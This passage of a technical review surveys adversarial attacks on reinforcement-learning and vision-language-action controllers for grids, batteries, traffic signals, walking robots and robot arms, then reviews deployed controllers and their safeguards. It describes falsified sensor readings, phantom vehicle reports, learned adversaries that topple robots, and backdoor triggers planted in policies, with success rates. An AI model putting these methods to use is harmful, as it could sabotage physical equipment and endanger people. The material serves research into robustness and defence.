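Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, falsified the readings of a controller on the 14-bus grid instead of attacking the lines. They first dropped or distorted readings at random to imitate ordinary faults. They then used a gradient-based attack that could change every reading by up to 10 per cent at every step. In most of these tests, the controller kept more than 90 per cent of its reward and its survival time. The gradient-based attack changed fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the controller's decisions.

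A third attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, cut both measures to below 30 per cent. It chose when to attack and could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. Even a simple check would flag a busy power line that suddenly appears to carry nothing. Tjhay and colleagues don't separate the damage caused by these crude changes from the damage caused by small ones, so it is unclear how well the attack would work with small changes alone.

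Chen and colleagues had found a much larger effect from small changes. Their own topology controller lost more than three-quarters of its reward when readings shifted by 5 per cent. But the controller was already poor, lasting an average of only 18 steps even with true readings.

### A home battery that charges at the wrong time

An attack on a building's energy controller usually has milder effects, at least for one building. Broda-Milian's master's thesis, *The ART of CityLearn* (2024), studied controllers that decide when a home battery charges and discharges. The simulator, CityLearn, replays recorded weather, demand and solar data from California. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) reports the main experiments. The controllers had 31 inputs, including weather forecasts, electricity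 prices and the battery's charge. In most tests the attacker could alter these inputs and knew the weights of the controller's neural network.

One attack changed about 99 per cent of the decisions made by a home's smart controller, but electricity consumption rose only from 88 to 91 per cent of what the same home would use without the controller. Most of the changed decisions were nearly as good as the originals, such as charging the battery slightly faster. Another attack forced the worst available decision every hour and raised consumption to 327 per cent, but it had to change temperature readings by several degrees at a time, which anyone checking the data would notice.

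Broda-Milian and colleagues then designed an attack intended to reverse each decision, so that the battery charges when it should discharge. They compared it with a direct attack intended to change each decision as much as possible. Both attacks could shift most readings by up to 5 per cent of their normal range. One controller used PPO to choose among 20 fixed charging levels, and the other used soft actor-critic (SAC), which can choose any level. In the table, "ramping" measures how abruptly the home's demand changes, and 1 is again the value without a smart controller.

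| Controller | Attack | Consumption | Daily peak | Ramping | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed levels | None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 | – |
| PPO, fixed levels | Direct | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 4.2% |
| PPO, fixed levels | Reversal | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 26.1% |
| SAC, any level | Direct | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 27% |
| SAC, any level | Reversal | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 95.7% |

Under the reversal attack, the home with the SAC controller used 24 per cent more electricity than it would have with no smart controller, and its daily peaks nearly doubled. The PPO controller still saved a little electricity, although it made the peaks worse. Broda-Milian and colleagues also trained a PPO controller that could choose any level, to find out whether the algorithm or the fixed levels made the difference. Fixed levels, which a designer can use without adding any defence software, reduced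 the attack's effect by about three-quarters.

These experiments examined stealth more closely than the grid studies did. Broda-Milian and colleagues made the reversal attack stealthier by limiting most changes to 3 per cent of a reading's range. They did not alter the clock or solar readings, and they ruled out impossible values such as negative sunlight. The attack still did about 50 per cent more damage to the SAC controller than a direct attack within the same limits, but it had a negligible effect on the PPO controller with fixed levels.

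Individual false readings looked plausible, and 97.6 per cent of their hourly changes stayed within the range of the true data. Over a whole run, however, the hourly changes in the false readings differed statistically from those in the true ones. A monitor that tracked these changes might eventually detect the attack, though it would have to allow for ordinary variation in weather and household habits.

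Broda-Milian also tested an attacker who had only recordings of what the controller observed and did. The attacker trained a copy of the controller on these recordings and used it to design the false readings. Random noise had to be about ten times as large as the attacker's changes to alter as many decisions. Counting altered decisions may exaggerate the danger, since the earlier attack changed nearly every decision but did little harm.

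One badly managed battery can't threaten a power grid. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that an attacker would need to control many homes or a very large consumer, such as an industrial park. They cite simulations of the Polish grid in which an attacker with good timing could cause cascading failures by controlling less than 5 per cent of total demand. CityLearn doesn't model the grid outside the homes, so it can't show whether hijacked battery controllers would have that effect.

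### Phantom cars at a junction

Traffic signals can receive reports from approaching vehicles by radio. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) studies how a group of drivers could send false reports to get more green lights. The test used SUMO, a simulator that tracks individual vehicles, with a map of Monaco and learned controllers at 30 junctions. The group had 30 of the 493 vehicles, and each could report itself as up to ten vehicles. The attackers learned by trial and error how many vehicles to report.

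The group's average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while other drivers' average wait rose from 25.3 seconds to 40.9. Reporting random numbers was enough to produce much of this effect, cutting the group's wait to 3.1 seconds and raising the others' to 34.7. Results for the other drivers varied so much between runs that the advantage of the trained attackers is uncertain.

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, which tested a single attacker at a simulated junction in Cologne. A PPO controller read the queue length and longest wait in each of eight lanes, and every ten seconds chose which lanes got a green light. The attacker could only add phantom cars to the two lanes of its own approach. It didn't know the controller's weights, but trained an imitation of the controller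 by watching the lights and its own queue.

The average wait rose from 5.3 seconds to 15.4 with up to ten phantom cars in each of the two lanes, and to 27.2 with up to 20 per lane. The attacker's approach got 66 per cent of the green time in the ten-car test, up from 46 per cent, and drivers on the other three approaches waited 14.8 seconds instead of 3.2. The attack also worked on five other controllers that Saleh and colleagues trained in the same way, though its effect was weaker on average.

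Always reporting the maximum number of phantom cars, without imitating the controller, was at least as effective, with average waits of 17.5 and 28.4 seconds. Random numbers of phantom cars produced waits of 9.8 and 16.2 seconds. Knowing the controller's weights barely helped an attacker who could only add cars on one approach. The controller was giving more green time to what appeared to be a long queue, as designed. A conventional signal that responds to queues would presumably do the same, but Saleh and colleagues didn't test one.

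They also tested a fixed-time signal, which ignores traffic and so can't be fooled by phantom cars. Its average wait was 38.9 seconds with no attack, longer than the learned signal's under any of these attacks. A city that replaced the learned controller with this timer for security would therefore make drivers wait longer every day than these attacks would. Only an attacker who could change every reading in either direction caused longer waits than the timer, averaging 56.4 seconds. A better-tuned timer might narrow the gap with the learned signal.

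### Driving policies

Fake queues at the Cologne junction delay traffic but do not cause collisions, because the controller can choose only among eight combinations of green lights, all of which keep conflicting traffic apart. A driving policy has no such built-in limit, and one wrong steering or braking command can cause a crash.

Demontis and colleagues' survey considers how well the published attacks apply to self-driving cars, which depends heavily on the access each attack requires. Of the attacks described earlier, moving obstacles requires access only to the road, while changing pixels requires access to the car's software or the link from its camera. The driver of another car trying to confuse the policy by behaving strangely would first need a copy of the policy to practise against.

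### What the simulators leave out

Real grids have protective relays, operators and software that checks readings, but the simulators only partly model these. In Chen and colleagues' test, the overloaded line stayed in service for hours, which a relay would normally prevent. Chung and Zhang counted voltage violations without modelling how protective equipment would respond. Grid2Op is more realistic in this respect because it simulates how an overload can lead to a blackout.

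An attack can cause harm even when relays protect the equipment. Broda-Milian points out that disconnections to keep lines from overheating are among the most common events in cascading failures, because the load moves to the remaining lines. *Smart Grid Security* (2024) cites a simulated attack on power-flow readings that succeeded on standard test grids despite protective mechanisms and automatic control of the generators. It also warns that detectors that track only the grid's frequency can miss carefully designed false data.

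None of the grid experiments included human operators. Tjhay and colleagues envision a controller that recommends actions to a human dispatcher, who can reject them, but in their simulation the controller's actions took effect directly. A dispatcher would have had plenty of time to notice an 8-hour overload, but would have much less time to work out what is wrong when one cut line leads to a blackout in 35 minutes.

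Newer test grids include more of the equipment and events that operators deal with. The largest grid in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) has planned maintenance, energy storage and an opponent that represents malicious or extreme events. Such an opponent tests how a controller copes with a damaged grid, but not whether it can recognize false meter readings.

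As in the experiments with simulated robots, the limits on false grid readings cap the size of the changes but don't require the readings to agree with each other. Chen and colleagues assume that changes of 5 per cent will get past the usual checks, and Tjhay and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that changes of up to 10 per cent can. But if the meter at one end of a line reads 5 per cent high and the meter at the other end reads 5 per cent low, the line appears to lose about a tenth of its power, which software that compares the two readings could detect. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed how an attacker can choose false values that agree with each other. Requiring this agreement leaves fewer ways to mislead a neural network, and none of these studies measured how much damage an attacker could still do.

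## Attacks tested on real robots and vehicles

In a simulator, an attacker can set any reading to an exact false value. On real hardware, cameras add noise, printers get colours slightly wrong and motors respond late, so an attack that depends on precise changes could fail. Tests on a real robot can break it, and few groups have run them with controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe was the first such test. They trained a network to drive an Anki Vector, a toy robot with a camera, around a small enclosure without hitting the walls. They then computed an image that would make the network choose the worst of its three actions (forward, left or right), printed it and put it in the robot's view. Because the print would never match the computed image exactly, they designed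 the image to work under many random crops, rotations and changes of brightness.

The patch was tested from 50 viewing angles. Directly in front of the robot, it caused the wrong action 55 per cent of the time when designed using the network's weights, and 50 per cent when designed using only queries to the network. Mounting it off-centre cut success to between 29 and 48 per cent. These figures are for single decisions. A robot that makes one wrong turn may correct itself at the next step, so the figures don't measure how often the patch would cause a crash.

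### A second policy that learns to make a robot fall

The most thorough hardware experiment so far is in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, in which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich attacked policies that control ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing roughly 50 kg. Their main target was a policy that the winning team had used in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for robots in tunnels and caves. The policy's inputs are data on the robot's joints, speed and orientation, and 208 measurements of ground height. It had been trained in simulation with plenty of noise and disturbance, and it rarely failed in the field.

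The attacker was a second neural policy that received the same observations as the walking policy and updated its interference 50 times a second. It was trained in simulation by ordinary reinforcement learning and lost reward for every step the robot stayed up. It earned extra reward for tilting or shaking the body and for overloading the joints, so it could start learning before it first made the robot fall. Like the learned attackers described earlier, it needed a working copy of its target to train against, but not the target's weights.

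An attacker whose reward was the reverse of the walking policy's, as in many earlier attacks, failed to make the robot fall. The attacker gains whenever the robot is penalized for walking badly, and a fall ends the run and stops those penalties, so it scored higher by keeping the robot upright and making it walk poorly.

An attacker trained this way tends to flip between its extreme values from one step to the next. Real errors in a robot's sense of orientation don't look like that, and Shi and colleagues wanted attacks that a robot might plausibly meet. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the attacker's training objective:

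$$\lambda \prod_i \lVert \theta_i \rVert_\infty$$

Here θ<sub>*i*</sub> stands for the weights of layer *i*, λ sets the penalty's strength, and the norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit in the layer. The product of the layers' norms limits how sharply the attacker's output can respond to its input. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, the product is 9, and a change of 0.01 in the inputs can't move any output by more than 0.09. A small penalty on this product therefore favours smooth attacks.

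The attacker also had to stay within fixed limits:

| What the attacker could change | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | 0.5 m/s either way |
| Commanded turning rate | 0.5 radians (about 29°) per second either way |
| Orientation reading (roll, pitch and yaw) | 3° either way |
| Force on the feet | 15 newtons either way |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit per step, so a false tilt took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°. The force limit was about the weight of a 1.5 kg bag.

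The team left the forces out of the hardware test because it could not reproduce them accurately on a real robot. False commands and orientation errors of up to 3° still made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. The team stopped the real run just before the robot fell, to avoid damaging it. When the team scaled the orientation errors down to a maximum of 2°, the robot stayed up in both. The paper shows that a weakness found in simulation also exists in the real robot, but it doesn't give the number of hardware runs, so readers can't tell how reliably an attacker could exploit it.

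An orientation error of 3° is realistic. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements and found errors of almost 3° while it walked on a flat indoor floor. They conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal operation is not negligible. This may slightly overstate the risk, because ordinary errors would have to follow a harmful pattern by chance while the commands also changed in a harmful way, and the policy's good record suggests this is rare. The finding matters more for detection, because an alarm sensitive enough to catch the attack by the size of the error alone would also go off during ordinary walking.

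In simulation, attackers could not topple the robot with only one kind of interference (commands, orientation errors or forces), but they succeeded when they combined any two. A plausible reason is that the policy can handle a small orientation error while walking steadily, or abrupt commands when its orientation reading is correct, but not both at once. Securing the command link would then have blocked the attack that worked on the real robot, though an attacker who could falsify the orientation by more than 3° might not need the commands.

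### What push tests and volunteers missed

Engineers usually test a walking robot by pushing it. Shi and colleagues compared that practice with their learned attack on a simpler ANYmal policy, which walks without information about the terrain. The attack could push the simulated robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The four standard tests used the same range of forces: a constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes at full strength in random directions, and a single impact lasting a fifth of a second. The learned attack made the robot fall every time, while none of the standard tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials.

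Researchers still use push tests. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) calls a walking policy robust after it recovered from three kicks. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that a robot withstood steady sideways pulls of 25 to 40 newtons and sudden ones of 85 to 100. These results are good evidence that a robot can withstand rough handling, but weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker, who would look for a sequence of small pushes that it can't handle.

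Shi and colleagues tested whether people could find such sequences by hand. They gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to push the simulated robot and override its sideways and turning commands with a joystick. Only three made the robot fall. For comparison, the team trained an attacker that could change its output only five times a second and received no joint readings, since a volunteer watching a screen couldn't get those either.

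| Attacker | Average time until the fall | Average roll rate in the fall |
|---|---|---|
| First successful volunteer | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Second successful volunteer | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Third successful volunteer | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned attacker | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

The learned attacker was faster and caused more violent falls. But it had trained at length in simulation, and five minutes is a short time for a human to find an attack. The result suggests that an afternoon of manual testing may not be enough to check a policy. It is weaker evidence of what a patient human saboteur could do.

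### Why random disturbances in training were not enough

Developers usually make walking policies more robust through domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator during training. Shi and colleagues trained a policy with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. A learned attacker with the same maximum force still toppled the robot. Randomisation helped, since the attacker had to push harder than it did against a policy trained without it, but the policy remained vulnerable to forces well within the range it had trained on.

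A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the robot falls only if the push stays within the right 90-degree range of directions for ten intervals in a row, or two seconds. Random pushes will do that about once in a million tries (4<sup>10</sup> is 1,048,576). Even a long training run will contain few such sequences, so the policy gets little practice at surviving them. An attacker that watches the robot and chooses each push in response can produce one on demand.

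Shi and colleagues defended the competition policy by retraining it with a 5 per cent chance of facing the learned attacker instead of the random disturbances. They kept the share low because a policy that faces the attacker too often can become overcautious. New attackers then failed to topple the robot, both in simulation and in real tests, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. In one real test, an operator was also disturbing the robot. The retrained policy followed speed commands about as accurately as before, with the average error changing by no more than 0.008 metres per second across four kinds of terrain.

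This result is impressive, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists. Each attacker tends to settle on one strategy, so Shi and colleagues can't guarantee that theirs found every weakness. In one experiment, they trained the simpler policy without any sideways pushes, and the first attacker toppled it by pushing from the left. Retraining fixed that, but the policy was still vulnerable to the next attacker, which pushed from the right. It resisted both only after a second round of retraining.

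The attacks also never falsified the competition policy's 208 measurements of ground height, which give an attacker far more numbers to alter than the orientation does. For safety, the team ran the real attacks only on flat ground, whereas in simulation one attacker learned to steer the robot to the edge of a staircase before tripping it. A later attack study on ANYmal, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), included an obstacle field but ran in simulation.

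Shi and colleagues used the same method to attack a conventional model-predictive controller for another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with the same limits on commands and orientation errors. In simulation, that robot fell too. The experiment can't rank the two kinds of controller because it involved a different machine, but it shows that a walking robot can be vulnerable to well-timed errors of a few degrees even without a neural policy. Walking is similar to the imaginary plant with the point of no return, because past a certain tilt no command can bring the robot back.

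### Small vehicles and drones

The clearest counts come from a test on a small car, a ROSMASTER R2, driving around an indoor track. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports this test alongside simulated attacks that relied on recordings of safe behaviour. The policy was trained on the car itself. A separate network compressed each camera image into 128 numbers, which the policy received along with the car's speed and turning rate. The attacker could shift each of these 130 values by up to 0.1, as an intruder in the car's vision software might, but did not try to fool the camera.

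The car left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 of the 300 steps. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 runs with random changes of the same size. Two older attacks with equally little access to the policy drove it off the track in 4 of 10 runs and 6 of 15. When the attacker had the policy's weights and could shift the values by up to 0.2, the car left the track in all 9 runs, typically after 35 steps. These samples are small, but the difference between 17 of 19 and 0 of 20 is far too large to be due to chance.

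Backdoors work on real robots too, though the older methods work much less well there. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, trained policies in simulation to drive a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to a goal without hitting anything. The robot used a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. Such a patch lets an attacker control part of the camera image but not the lidar readings, which differ on every approach. A trigger that the policy learned with one set of distances may therefore fail with another.

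To solve this, they trained the policy on a family of patches from an image-generating network, randomly varying the patches' size, brightness and contrast. They inserted the patches at the 5 per cent of training steps that most affected what the policy learned. The table compares this method with three older ones on the real robot. One of them, BadRL, also selects the most important steps.

| Backdoor method | Reached the goal, no patch | Obeyed the patch |
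|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets, which had succeeded every time in its own simulated tests, did worst here. The new method's success rate also fell, to 43.4 per cent, when it used a single fixed patch instead of a family of patches. The paper gives percentages without the number of trials, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

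The attack also requires control of the training program, because Huang and colleagues' procedure adds a separate training step that pushes the policy towards the attacker's chosen action. Their description gives the attacker less access, only the ability to alter a small share of the training data. A dishonest supplier of trained policies could therefore carry out the attack, but not an outsider who can only slip false records into a data set.

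One of the chosen actions was to drive straight ahead, and with the patch in view the robot ran into an obstacle. Its lidar readings were correct throughout, but they didn't help because both sensors fed the same network, which had learned to let the patch override the lidar. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) attacks the camera-driven policy of another small wheeled robot. That robot's lidar was connected only to an emergency stop outside the policy, and a poisoned or misled policy can't influence a stop wired that way.

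There is much less evidence from real drones. In a bachelor's thesis, *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors against Cyber-Attacks*, Belkadi (2024) trained an attacker to disturb a learned controller's commands with as little interference as possible. Belkadi also flew learned controllers on real quadrotors, including the palm-sized Crazyflie, but a student project is weak evidence. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb a drone's stabilised camera. In flight, the attack made an industrial-grade drone's built-in tracker switch to the wrong target in 60 per cent of attempts, with no knowledge of its software. The attack didn't involve a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

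The stronger results on attacks against learned drone controllers still come from simulations. False satellite-navigation signals cut mission success from about 98 per cent to below 30 per cent in Panda's *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026). Salehi and Pattabiraman altered a drone's commands in *ASGARD* (2026) but left transfer to real aircraft for future work.

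### Robot arms that follow instructions

Most recent hardware attacks target robot arms run by vision-language-action models. The models tested learned mainly by imitating demonstrations. Some developers also train such models with reinforcement learning, but nobody seems to have published a hardware attack on one. The tests are still relevant because they attack a deep network through a real camera while it controls a robot arm.

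The best-documented attack is in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026). The researchers placed a printed patch in the workspace of a ROKAE arm run by the model OpenVLA-7B, and ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. The patch cut the success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on the other. The arm was fairly unreliable even without the patch, but that can't account for a drop of this size.

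A failed grasp is usually harmless, but an attacker who can choose what the arm does instead is more worrying. Two studies come close to that kind of control. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a printed patch made a Franka arm freeze halfway through putting bread in a basket. The arm carried on when someone removed the patch and froze again when they put it back. This was a demonstration with no reported success rate. *AttackVLA* (2025) planted backdoors in a model so that a trigger would start a sequence of movements, such as picking up fried chicken and putting it in the rubbish bin. On a real Franka arm, this worked half the time, compared with 20 per cent for an older backdoor and 42.5 per cent for an attack on an untampered model. All three attacks were less successful than in simulation.

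Attackers can use three-dimensional objects as well as flat prints. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) misled camera-guided policies with patterned cubes and cylinders, which were only slightly less effective in the real world than in the simulator. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) made a real two-armed robot miss its grasp by placing such an object in the scene, and reports a transfer rate from simulation of 81 to 82 per cent. An intruder who can leave an object on a workbench needs no access to the robot's software during the attack, though designing the object usually requires a copy of the model or a similar one.

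### How much harm these robots could do

The researchers took care to avoid injuries, and nobody was hurt. Most of the machines were too small and slow to do much harm. The TurtleBot3 weighs about a kilogram and its policy could drive it at no more than 0.22 metres per second, so it would have at most about 0.02 joules of kinetic energy in a collision. The car's safety limit was 0.36 metres per second. These tests show that an attacker can take control of a real robot's behaviour from its owner, but how dangerous that is depends on the robot.

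*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes bent joints, cracked housings and long repairs after falls by the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that is 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 200 joules, thousands of times the energy of the moving TurtleBot3, and could injure a child or someone kneeling beside it. Nobody appears to have published a hardware attack on a humanoid controlled by reinforcement learning. The closest work is *Keep on Going* (2025), in which a learned attacker tries to unbalance the G1, but the purpose was to train more robust policies.

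An emergency stop that protects people around a wheeled robot can make a walking robot fall. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes how an attacker could exploit this by fooling the lidar into reporting an obstacle while the robot is on a staircase. The robot would stop as designed and fall within half a second. A false command that forces a change of gait could make it fall in under a tenth of a second, possibly onto a person. These are hypothetical scenarios, not tests, but the timings leave a human operator no time to intervene. The survey recommends replacing the plain stop with recovery movements that keep the robot stable.

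*SafeFall* (2025) was designed to protect a robot during falls it can no longer avoid. It adds a small network that detects these falls and a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that takes over when one begins. On the G1, it cut the peak contact force by 68 per cent, but it won't necessarily protect people standing nearby.

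## Learned controllers in service and how they fail without an attacker

Several companies already let trained controllers run large equipment for months or years at a time. Their records show how these controllers handle worn pumps, drifting sensors and hot summers when nobody is attacking them, which attack experiments can't show. Most of the figures come from the companies that built or bought the controllers.

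### Google's data centres

In 2016 DeepMind gave the operators of Google's data centres software that recommended cooling settings. Evans and Gao (2016) announced the result in a post titled *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. The operators had to carry out the recommendations themselves and found this too much work, so the two companies built a version that controls the equipment directly.

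*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, deep neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software then picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those within the safety limits. Average energy savings, compared with the plants' performance before AI control, rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later.

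The networks run with eight safeguards. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the chosen action against limits that the operators wrote, and the data centre's own control system then checks it against a separate set. Gamble and Gao call this two-layer verification. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant contact, presumably so that either side can quickly detect a failed link.

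Other safeguards apply after a command has taken effect. Software continuously monitors whether the AI is keeping the plant within its limits. If it isn't, the system automatically falls back to a neutral state, handing over gradually to prevent sudden changes to the equipment. The older hand-written rules can still run the plant without the AI, and the operators can override the AI at any time.

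Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result. This is one reason not to read the difference between 40 and 30 per cent as a decline, and another is that the 40 per cent was a maximum.

Both figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 2016 claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The 2018 figure is based on a comparison with past performance, so some of the savings could be due to milder weather or newer equipment rather than the controller. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve.

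Google has published little about the system since. In July 2022, The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting the data centres' cooling. There seems to be no later public confirmation that the system is running.

There is some doubt about whether the controller in Google's data centres counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source, because it might be a form of predictive control. But Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind and Google, call their own method reinforcement learning and write that its core is similar to that of the Google controller. The label matters little for security, because a deep network's predictions determine what the equipment does in either case.

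Large savings may not require a deep network. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a data-centre controller that learned a simple linear model of how fans and water valves affect the temperature of the server floor, then used it for model-predictive control. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that this controller cut costs at Google's data centres by 17.9 per cent, and describes the result as rigorously documented. The linear controller ran different equipment from the 2018 system, so the percentages don't show which method is better.

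### A distillation column in Japan

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, now owned by ENEOS Materials, a distillation column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with very similar boiling points. The liquid in the column must stay near a set level or product quality suffers. The column should also use as much waste heat as possible, because steam is expensive. Conventional controllers had failed to balance these aims, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

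The automation company Yokogawa used a simulator built from the plant's design information to train a reinforcement learning controller for the two valves. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller then ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022, and that the products met their specifications. Yokogawa (2023) adds results from almost a year of operation, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The steam used to maintain the column's liquid level fell by 40 per cent compared with manual control.

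The longest record comes from the customer, ENEOS Materials. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports the talk, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. ENEOS has good reason to notice failures because its own product is at stake, but it would be unlikely to discuss them at its supplier's conference. No independent body seems to have checked the record.

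ENEOS and Yokogawa introduced the controller in stages. Engineers first compared its proposed actions with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Then, for six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. Once it controlled the valves directly, fixed rules still limited its commands, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active.

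In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Such moves can save energy that a human would waste, but they also make supervision harder. If good decisions often look strange, an operator has less reason to stop a strange one that is bad.

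Yokogawa's accounts differ somewhat on how well the controller handled changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. The later account describes a new, more stable version that began operating in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These could both be true if the old model would still have worked, or if the accounts refer to different shutdowns. Either way, the four-year record covers at least two versions of the model, so it doesn't show how one fixed policy performs over four years.

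### The ENEOS controller probably isn't a deep network

The algorithm at Yokkaichi is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. A Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) traces it to an earlier method for robots, Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, describes that method in detail. It scores a possible action by comparing the present situation and the action with stored examples:

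$$\hat{Q}(x) = \sum_i w_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

*x* is the situation and action together, *x<sub>i</sub>* is a stored example, *w<sub>i</sub>* is a learned weight, and σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. With σ = 1, an example at distance 1 contributes 61 per cent of its weight, and one at distance 3 contributes about 1 per cent. When a robot hand learned to unscrew a bottle cap, the sum needed about 2,500 terms.

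Cui treats deep reinforcement learning as a separate line of work. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested a closely related algorithm for chemical plants on a simulated plant. That algorithm also uses a kernel approximation. Yokogawa's announcements don't describe the model inside the Yokkaichi controller, but the controller's name and origins strongly suggest that it uses kernels.

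The best-documented long record in the chemical industry is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can run real equipment, but very weak evidence about deep networks. The same is true of a newer installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa (2025) announced that several agents using this algorithm now jointly control acid gas removal. In the first results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and steam, and about 5 per cent less electricity, though the detailed evaluation was still under way. The agents again work inside an existing control system that keeps its own safety functions.

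### Two buildings with a proper comparison

Luo and colleagues did use deep networks in their cooling trials, and they measured the savings more carefully than Google had. They ran the trials at two plants, one cooling several university buildings and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months, control alternated daily between the AI and Trane's hand-written rules. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

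Energy use was about 9 per cent lower under the AI than under Trane's rules at the university, and 13 per cent lower at the mixed-use complex. These savings are well below Google's 30 per cent, but the baselines differ, and Trane had tuned its rules before the trials. The AI kept temperatures and flows within the agreed limits most of the time, about as often as the rules did.

The team also restricted what the network decided. A set of rules chose how many chillers to run, because chillers were not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours and the network looked only 15 minutes ahead. The building's operator had to flip a switch before the AI could take control. If the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or found no permitted action, the old rules took over until someone flipped the switch again.

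Other operators report similar results. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes lower energy and water use in its data centres, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent at another production site in 2025. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

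### Fusion plasmas

Holding a fusion plasma in place is probably the most demanding physical task a deep reinforcement learning controller has performed. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Stretching the plasma vertically improves performance but makes it unstable, so it drifts up or down faster and faster unless the magnets correct it.

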